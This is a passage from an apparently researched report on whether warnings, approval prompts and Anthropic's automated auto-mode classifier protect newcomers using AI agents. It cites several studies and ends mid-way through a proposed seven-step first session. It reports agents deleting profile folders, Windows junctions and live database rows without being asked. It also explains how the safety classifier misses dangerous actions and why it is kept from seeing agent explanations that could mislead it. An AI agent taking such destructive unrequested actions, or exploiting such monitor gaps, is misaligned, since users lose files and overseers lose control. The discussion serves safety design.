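One of the best measurements of habituation comes from phone security research that predates today's chatbots. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week experiment with 102 students who used their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students first had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

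At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55 percent, while those whose warning design kept changing still rejected 76 percent. Students did somewhat better after a day without warnings, but not enough to stop the decline.

The students knew the rules, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the drop. Some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms, since nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. But nothing bad happened in either group, so the gap of 21 percentage points between them suggests that the unchanging design caused much of the drop.

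The students saw an average of about 71 warnings each. Someone who has chatted with an AI system for two years has probably seen its disclaimer far more often, mostly in conversations where a mistake hardly mattered. Few new users of agents are therefore seeing the disclaimer for the first time.

Habituation may weaken even a new warning. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent, unimportant notification carried over to a security warning that people saw only once. Another paper with the same main title reports that the effect was weaker when warnings looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different response. If a vendor replaces an old disclaimer with a new caution about deleted files, in the same place and the same small print, few people will probably read it.

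It is less clear whether a more prominent disclaimer would help. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, health and AI, and found that the disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much they said it influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version. That casts doubt on the measure, so the survey is weak evidence about placement.

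### Understanding and believing it

People can draw the wrong conclusion from the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes." Some of Todkar's participants took it as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. These few comments don't establish how common such reactions are. Agent users may also double-check the agent's report instead of their files.

People can accept that AI makes mistakes and still trust the output in front of them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to systems that answer on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot. It describes a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. A user could likewise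 agree that agents make mistakes and still believe a report of "212 duplicates removed".

People also vary widely in how readily they check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and let them consult any other source. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some always checked and others never did. The study didn't test a warning, but a disclaimer would be redundant for people who always check and would have to overcome settled trust in those who never do.

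### Acting on it

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a typical disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three written cases. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Some students saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for students who didn't see it.

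The title slightly overstates the result. The students took so little of ChatGPT's advice to begin with that a warning could not have reduced their use of it much. The data are also compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. And the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so the advice wasn't clearly wrong. Even if the warning had made students ignore ChatGPT completely, the trial couldn't have shown that they were better off.

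### Less reliance and better reliance

A useful warning makes people reject wrong output without making them reject correct output too. Suppose an agent completes 100 jobs, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Without a warning, the user accepts 90 percent of each kind, or 72 correct jobs and 18 incorrect ones. The table shows how many the user accepts after two different warnings.

| | Warning A | Warning B |
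|---|---|---|
| Sound jobs accepted (of 80) | 48 | 72 |
| Wrong jobs accepted (of 20) | 12 | 6 |

Warning A makes the user more suspicious of everything. The user rejects six wrong jobs but also 24 sound ones, so the error rate among accepted jobs stays at 20 percent (18 of 90 before the warning, 12 of 60 after). Warning B helps the user tell good work from bad, and only 6 of the 78 accepted jobs are wrong, or about 8 percent. A researcher who measured only how often people accept the agent's work would conclude that Warning A was more effective, because it lowered acceptance more.

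Warning A can still be worth having if each error destroys something irreplaceable, because avoiding six errors then justifies redoing 24 jobs by hand. It probably isn't worth having if the user has a backup.

A standing disclaimer appears on sound and wrong work alike, so users can't use it to distinguish between them. It can help users judge which work to rely on only by prompting them to check for errors.

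### A disclaimer tested against two alternatives

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both kinds of change in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 people, recruited online, to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in each of two photographed jars. Participants answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

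One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a one-sentence reminder to verify it. A third saw the words with the lowest model confidence highlighted in red or pink. The fourth got an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The results below for the logic questions cover cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means people couldn't tell them apart.

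| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the simplest measure and the only one that improved the ratio significantly. It resembles Warning B. Highlighting and implied answers look more like Warning A, although the drop in following good advice could be due to chance.

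But on the jar task, none of the three improved the ratio under any of the researchers' three definitions of following advice. Only one of the twelve comparisons was therefore significant, and with a p-value of 0.04, that result could easily be luck. The disclaimer also didn't significantly raise the share of correct final answers on either task. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This reading is odd because the clearest result was a change in behaviour, though only on one task.

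The conditions were also close to ideal for a disclaimer. It was attached to the advice, and the median participant finished in under ten minutes, too soon to get used to it. Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best on new users and in short interactions, and that their effect may fade with long use. Participants had also just tried each question themselves, so they had an answer to compare with the advice. People who delegate a task to an agent usually don't, because they delegate it to avoid trying it first.

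### "I'm not sure, but..."

Unlike a standing disclaimer, expressed doubt can vary from one answer to the next. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested its effects on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look anything up. Some worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023.

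In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8 percent of the time and gave correct answers 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 and 63.9 percent in the group that saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. People without AI were correct 74.2 percent of the time, about the same as the best group with AI, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

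The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have helped by making people check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. When the system was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 percent. When it was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy only from 92.2 to 89.2 percent. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy more when the system was wrong, from 32.8 to 48.0 percent, but also lowered it more when the system was right, from 94.8 to 83.1 percent. This breakdown was exploratory, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the main result.

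On the questions the system got wrong, people who saw hedged answers still did worse than people without AI, who answered 64.7 percent correctly. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges. This gives some support to the worry that honest warnings put customers off, though it measures what people said after one session, not whether they came back.

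Wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In a trivia experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer instead of looking it up themselves. They relied on it 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 percent when it began "I am certain it's". The rates were 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's", though few speakers could explain the difference between those phrases. If a model's choice between such phrases is purely stylistic, it will still change how much people trust the model.

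Microsoft suggests first-person hedges to designers as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. A more basic problem with agents is that they don't hedge when they make a confident error, such as emptying the Windows junctions. If a vendor made its agent hedge about everything, the hedges would become another standing disclaimer.

### Whether the older results still hold

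These experiments used old models, but that matters less than it would in a test of the models' abilities, because the researchers controlled how often the advice was wrong. However, people who are used to better models probably trust them more, and real errors are now much rarer than one in two. Checking therefore finds an error less often, so a notice that prompts people to check during a short experiment may not keep doing so for long.

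Wrong advice from AI still misled people in research from 2026. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may well have helped. But if physicians remain vulnerable after 20 hours of training, a one-sentence disclaimer under a text box is unlikely to protect a beginner.

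Later work also suggests that people find expressed doubt less useful than evidence they can inspect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Some saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, some an explanation of its verdict, and some only a certainty score. In all three groups, people most often named the underlying documents as the most useful information. The study used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, but the documents would be just as useful with a better one.

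For the two similar contracts, this suggests that an agent should show both files side by side, as well as explaining why it thinks one is a duplicate. People still have to look at the files, though. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added links to evidence to an agent's record, the links did not clearly make people more accurate.

### Naming the failure and the precaution

A warning can be general, stating only that something may be wrong, or it can describe a specific failure and what to do about it, for example: "The agent may delete files it mistakes for duplicates. Copy this folder before you start."

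Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider specific warnings more promising, mainly because of a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues. In that study, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail were better at catching its errors and relied on it more appropriately, in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues stress that there is still little evidence of this kind. Their paper is a review and adds no new test, and the studies it compares differ in much more than the wording of the warning.

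Apart from the results, there is good reason to expect specific warnings to work better, because people already ration their attention. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, users of generative AI described checking more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help them decide how closely to check. An accountant who is warned that the agent can overwrite the only copy of last year's sales figures can see that this task deserves more care than most.

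Specific warnings have weaknesses too. A user warned about duplicates may check carefully for those and miss a spreadsheet that the agent overwrote. Vendors would also have to know which failures are likely in a given task and update the warnings as models change. Even then, users may miss a failure they were warned about, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed.

A vendor can also undermine its own warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation posting a disclaimer usually also advertises the system, and that people who hear a tool is reliable may treat its output as already checked. Anthropic's promise of "polished work" from Cowork could have this effect.

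### From answers to actions

Almost all of this evidence concerns answers, which a person can reject before anything happens. If an agent expresses doubt only in its final report, it is too late to prevent a deletion. The agent has to express doubt before it acts, by asking a question or requesting approval, and people can tire of these prompts too.

Warnings about actions also have an advantage that the experiments on answers don't measure. A user who reads doubtful advice has to work out whether it is right, but a user about to hand over a folder can copy it first, which protects against a wrong deletion even if the user wouldn't have recognised the mistake. A specific warning could therefore work for beginners who can't judge the agent's work, because it would only have to persuade them to do one simple thing at the right moment.

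Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing agent users who received a warning with those who did not. The closest study of newcomers may be *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which observed 20 computer science students who knew chatbots well but had little experience of delegating to agents. They used OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. The study examined how the students' trust varied with the privacy, stakes and reversibility of a task, when they wanted manual control, and whether they objected more to errors or to an agent exceeding its authority. None of these questions concerns the effect of a warning, and computer science students are not typical beginners.

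The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could ask newcomers to tidy a folder with an agent, include a few files that look like duplicates but aren't, and show them no notice, a general one or a specific one. They would count how many people copied the folder, how many noticed a wrong deletion, and how many gave up on a task the agent would have done well. Without the last count, a warning could look successful just by scaring people off.

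Such an experiment would need more people than most studies of agents have had. Suppose that 20 percent of newcomers would copy the folder without a specific warning and 35 percent would with one, a large effect for one sentence. Each group would need about 140 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. To test whether the effect fades as people get used to the agent, the researchers would have to invite the same people back several weeks later, after the agent had tidied many folders without a mistake.

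## Approval prompts and automatic checks

An approval prompt warns users of a risk while they can still stop the action. But an agent may produce dozens of them in an afternoon, nearly all for harmless actions, and most users approve almost everything. Anthropic now lets an automated check decide by default in most of its apps. This probably prevents more damage than the prompts did, but many newcomers will now rarely see them.

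### What a user has to understand

In a programming agent, an approval prompt typically shows a command and asks the user to allow or refuse it. The agent that deleted a user's profile folder after making a backup may not have shown one, but a prompt for that deletion would have included "rm -rf" followed by /c/Users/name. To refuse it, the user would have had to know what "rm -rf" does and that the path led to their own profile. A user needs no programming knowledge to judge that making a backup doesn't require deleting their profile, but they can only make that judgment if they understand that the command would delete it.

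Programmers have this trouble too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved prompts that showed commands but not their effects on files. A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. People report damage more often than near misses, so these counts don't show how often a prompt prevented a loss.

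A prompt written for a newcomer would describe the effect: "Permanently delete 212 files from Contracts 2023? You won't be able to get them back." Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed. Software can determine this for a plain deletion, but not reliably for a script whose effects depend on what it finds. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach, not just one action. Otherwise, a user who refuses one deletion command may soon be asked to approve another that deletes the same files.

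### How people answer

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and let them choose more than one answer. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Most respondents, however, said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

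Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. So did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43 percent among those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents.

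This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect users by telling them about accidents, but a survey can't show causation. Developers who approve actions carelessly may run into more problems and so know about more of them. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands.

Usage records make people look less careful than they say they are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. To test whether users read the prompts, someone has to show them a request they should refuse.

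### The planted command

Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 people, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran auto mode's automated check on the same commands.

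The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the check stopped 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, or 11 percent, and the testers approved 110 of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so these testers would have added almost nothing.

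People also got worse as sessions went on. Even early in a session, when their attention was fresh, testers stopped only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5 percent, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. This decline is called approval fatigue, and it resembles the way people get used to disclaimers.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the result, since it advertises that auto mode lets teams get more work done. The gap is too large for modest bias to explain, but the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake, but knowing that they were under evaluation may also have made them more careful than usual. They were professional testers doing programming work, so the study doesn't show how an accountant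 would respond to a prompt about a folder of invoices. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder for both people and the check to recognise.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real life than the experiment, but they make a weaker comparison because users chose their own mode. If people choose manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm even if the approval prompts help.

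### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This is likely because plans concern decisions users are used to making. In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Someone who leaves the choice of commands to the agent has little basis for judging them one by one.

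A new user can probably judge a plan like "I will number the 14 files in alphabetical order" much better than the command that does it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the files and proposes changes, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. Users can also edit the plan or send it back for more work, and when they approve it, they can choose whether to review each edit. They can request a plan by typing "/plan" before a request.

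But the 39 percent doesn't show that people are good at finding dangerous plans. A user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or because seeing it made them change their mind, and Anthropic didn't plant flaws in plans to test whether users noticed them. A plan can also sound harmless but go wrong in the details. The developer with the Windows junctions, for instance, couldn't have learned from "Rebuild the mirror" where those junctions led. Reviewing a plan mostly helps users catch wrong assumptions about the task, and hardly helps them catch mistakes in carrying it out.

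Products don't always offer this kind of review where it would help. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (August 2026 copy) describes two versions of the side panel through which Claude operates a web browser. With manual approval on, the classic version shows a plan listing the websites Claude will use, while the newer Cowork version shows no plan and instead prompts the user to approve each action. The Cowork version defaults to auto mode, so most users won't see those prompts either.

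### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's oversight of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

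Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), but in 17 percent of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder points out that even they let the agent work without interruption in more than 90 percent of turns.

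The data come from programmers, whose work is unusually easy to test, and from a time when Claude Code asked for approval by default. These users first approved actions one at a time, and later learned when to interrupt. Nobody yet knows whether people who start in auto mode will also learn when to interrupt.

Based on these results, Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later experiment with planted commands supports this argument. It gives less support to the alternative of having a person watch the agent and step in. Nobody tested that approach in the same way, and it would have been too slow in the junction case.

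### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, an action in Claude Code goes through up to four steps, as Anthropic describes them:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has set for allowing, refusing or asking about particular actions. It ignores rules so broad that they would let almost any command run.
2. With a few exceptions, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder without further review.
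3. A second AI model, called the classifier, reviews most other actions and blocks those that look destructive, exceed the request or reach into unfamiliar systems.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says those explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. In the version described there, a quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders anything the first flagged.

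Anthropic tested that version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted to interrupt users far less often. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since changed the model behind the classifier.

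In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might have treated "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. An underspecified prompt can therefore cause errors by the classifier as well as the agent. Clear limits help both. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload the code until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction when the program summarises a long session.

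Two features of auto mode can cause problems for beginners. First, it lets the agent edit files in the working folder without a check. This suits programmers, who keep a version history, but in an ordinary folder the agent may overwrite the only copy of a file. Second, Anthropic notes that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the prompt calls for them. Agents already ask too little about what they must not touch, so beginners using auto mode have even more reason to write "ask me before you start" in their prompts.

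### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, but Cowork still defaulted to manual approval for Enterprise customers.

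The change affects newcomers most. People who last chose manual approval in Cowork keep it, while those who have never chosen get the default. In Claude Code, the first session to start in auto mode by default shows a notice linking to the manual, which warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". In a terminal, the notice appears only once, so someone who skips it may not know they had a choice.

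The published tests cover Claude Code, not Cowork. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it has not published a comparable experiment with office workers and their documents.

### What newcomers gain and lose

Automatic checks could reduce the risk of damage much more than human approval does. In the earlier example of one damaging action per 1,000 tasks, the chance of damage within 500 tasks was about 39 percent. A person who stops 13.6 percent of dangerous actions would lower that chance to about 35 percent, and a check that stops 89 percent would lower it to about 5 percent. These estimates assume that the rates for planted commands apply to real mistakes and that every damaging action reaches the check. Neither assumption is quite true, but the check would still prevent more damage than the person even if it performed considerably worse than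 in the test.

With fewer approval prompts, newcomers have fewer chances to learn that the agent can be wrong. A prompt shows them that the agent is about to do something to their files, and a curious user might ask why. Still, this loss may be smaller than it seems. A user who approves 50 harmless commands in a row mostly learns that clicking "Allow" is safe, and people who have never had to approve anything may pay more attention when a prompt does appear.

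A beginner could learn more from a blocked action than from an approved one, because the block shows a specific mistake that the agent nearly made. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of its business customers, include a block. Claude Code notifies the user and keeps a list of recent blocks, but the agent usually finds another way to continue, so a beginner may never look at the list. A session without blocks can also mislead, because the check doesn't warn about the dangerous actions it misses. Beginners who hear that an automated check reviews risky actions may feel safer than they should, given the 11 percent of allowed commands.

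### Prompts worth keeping

Approval prompts make most sense for actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to describe, such as permanently deleting files, paying money or sending messages. A user can answer "Send this email to 40 clients?" without knowing how to program. Such prompts could also be rare enough that users keep noticing them. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its developer platform were irreversible. The estimate relies on Claude's reading of each action and may not hold for office work.

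In auto mode, Cowork keeps its default prompt before permanent deletion. Anthropic is also gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting for individual tools in connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. If a user chooses this setting for the tool that sends email, Claude asks for approval before each use, whatever the mode. But the setting covers only that tool, and the user has to find it and turn it on.

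The opposite setting, "Always allow", has a risk that newcomers are unlikely to expect. In auto mode, a tool with this setting runs without a prompt or the automated check, unless its connector marks it as destructive. Someone who chooses it to stop repeated prompts about email may wrongly think that the automated check will decide instead.

The guidance on payments is less consistent. The August guide for Chrome lists purchases and permanent deletions among the actions Claude may not take in any mode, which protects users better than a prompt could. For Cowork, Anthropic only advises manual approval, so the user has to recognise the risk in advance.

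Letting users write their own rules beforehand may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and automated review, using a simulated agent that went beyond its instructions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results from 113 participants, the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants mostly set their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide later, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

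The remaining prompts would protect people better if the automated check also ran. With "Always ask", the user's answer replaces the check, so a careless click on "Allow once" lets the agent send an email that nothing has checked. A prompt could show any problem the check found, such as recipients the user never mentioned, and let the user decide whether that was intended.

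## How a first session can teach the risk

In auto mode, newcomers may give an agent dozens of tasks before they see an approval prompt, so a vendor that wants them to understand the risk has to teach it some other way. The first session is a good time to do this. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 people trying out two agents, lists premature trust and a mistaken idea of how the agent works among five barriers they faced. What people learn in the first session may also last. According to research cited in *Assistant or Actor?*, early experiences with a multi-purpose AI system shape what people expect of it later, and they revise those expectations cautiously.

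### Hearing about failures and seeing them

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people learn more from seeing an automated system fail than from hearing that it can. They trained 24 people to supervise a simulated spacecraft life support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees received wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had seen failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The people who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least.

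A follow-up by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey the same year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used missed alarms instead. The researchers told all the engineering students that the aid could fail and to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the missed fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen some.

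When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what it had not learned from the warning. A failure on a simulator does no harm, but an agent user could lose a year of notes learning the same lesson. However, practice with missed alarms had not made the students warier of wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

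It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey warned all 88 of their students to check every diagnosis, and gave half of them a wrong one at the start of the session. All the students got a wrong diagnosis at the end, and 2 of the 44 with the early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 without it. With five correct diagnoses in between, 0 of 22 students with the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of 22 without it. With 20 in between, 2 of 22 followed it, compared with 3 of 22. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit fades, and the students with the early failure kept checking slightly more throughout. But the study gives no reason to expect one bad experience to protect anyone for months.

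A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. The experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The students in them had practised for hours and knew exactly which readings to check. A newcomer to agents who only learns to be suspicious won't know where to look, so a practice failure should also teach a particular check, such as comparing the files before and after the agent changes them.

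### What short lessons have achieved

Several recent studies have tested short lessons about AI, though with chatbots and question answering, not agents.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised judging prompts and answers. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people a particular model's strengths and weaknesses, then asked when they would use it. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help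 consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions.

In the table, d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large.

| Study | Lesson | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, read for about 4 minutes | 36 | Followed 49% of wrong advice, against 56% without the lesson (d = −0.25, not significant); rejected 37% of correct advice, against 19% (d = 0.78) |
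| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | 116 | After accepting a vague prompt, asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% (d = 0.80) |
| Stringham and colleagues | Descriptions of one model's strengths and weaknesses | 20 | Predicted the model's failures better than before (d = 0.88) |
| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images | 592 | Rated their intention to ask riskier questions at about 2.4 or 2.7 out of 5, against 3.1 |

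The general text did the most harm. Students who read it accepted less of ChatGPT's advice, but the drop was larger for correct advice than for wrong advice, so they became more suspicious but no better at telling correct advice from wrong. With 36 students, this could be partly luck, but TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that Peters and Scharlau found a similar effect, in which urging people to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance on an image task.

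The more specific lessons look better, but the evidence for them is limited. The French pupils took their test only two days after the workshop, classes attended according to the school's timetable, and the pupils' final scores were only slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3). Stringham and colleagues had no comparison group and asked the same questions twice. Their participants also misapplied some descriptions, and their accuracy in predicting failures on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64 to 12 percent. The health lesson lowered people's intention to ask riskier questions without affecting the less risky ones, as a good warning should, but people may not act on their intentions.

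### A first session in seven steps

Nobody seems to have tested a complete first session for agent users, so the order below is based on these results and on lessons from known accidents. Suppose somebody wants an agent to sort a folder of invoices.

1. State what can go wrong. The user learns that the agent may delete or overwrite invoices while sorting them. Concrete examples help people recognise a risk. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading short scenarios, participants recognised all 23 kinds from experience.
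2. Check that a backup exists outside the agent's reach. PocketOS lost its backups because they were stored with the data. A box marked "I have a backup" proves only that somebody ticked it, so the software should look for the backup itself or ask the user to restore one file.
3. Give access to one folder of copies. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for people who don't program, calls such a copy an "undo button" and recommends making it before the agent writes anything. The software could make the copy automatically, which would protect even users who skipped the first two steps.
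4. Start with a task that can be undone. This is also the place for a planted error. The agent could sort 20 invented invoices, delete one as a false duplicate and report success. The session would then show the user what happened and how to find it. Later exercises should use different errors, such as an overwritten file, because practice with one kind may not carry over to another.
5. Show a plan, including which invoices the agent will treat as duplicates. In *Assistant or Actor?*, students regretted actions that the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result as successful.
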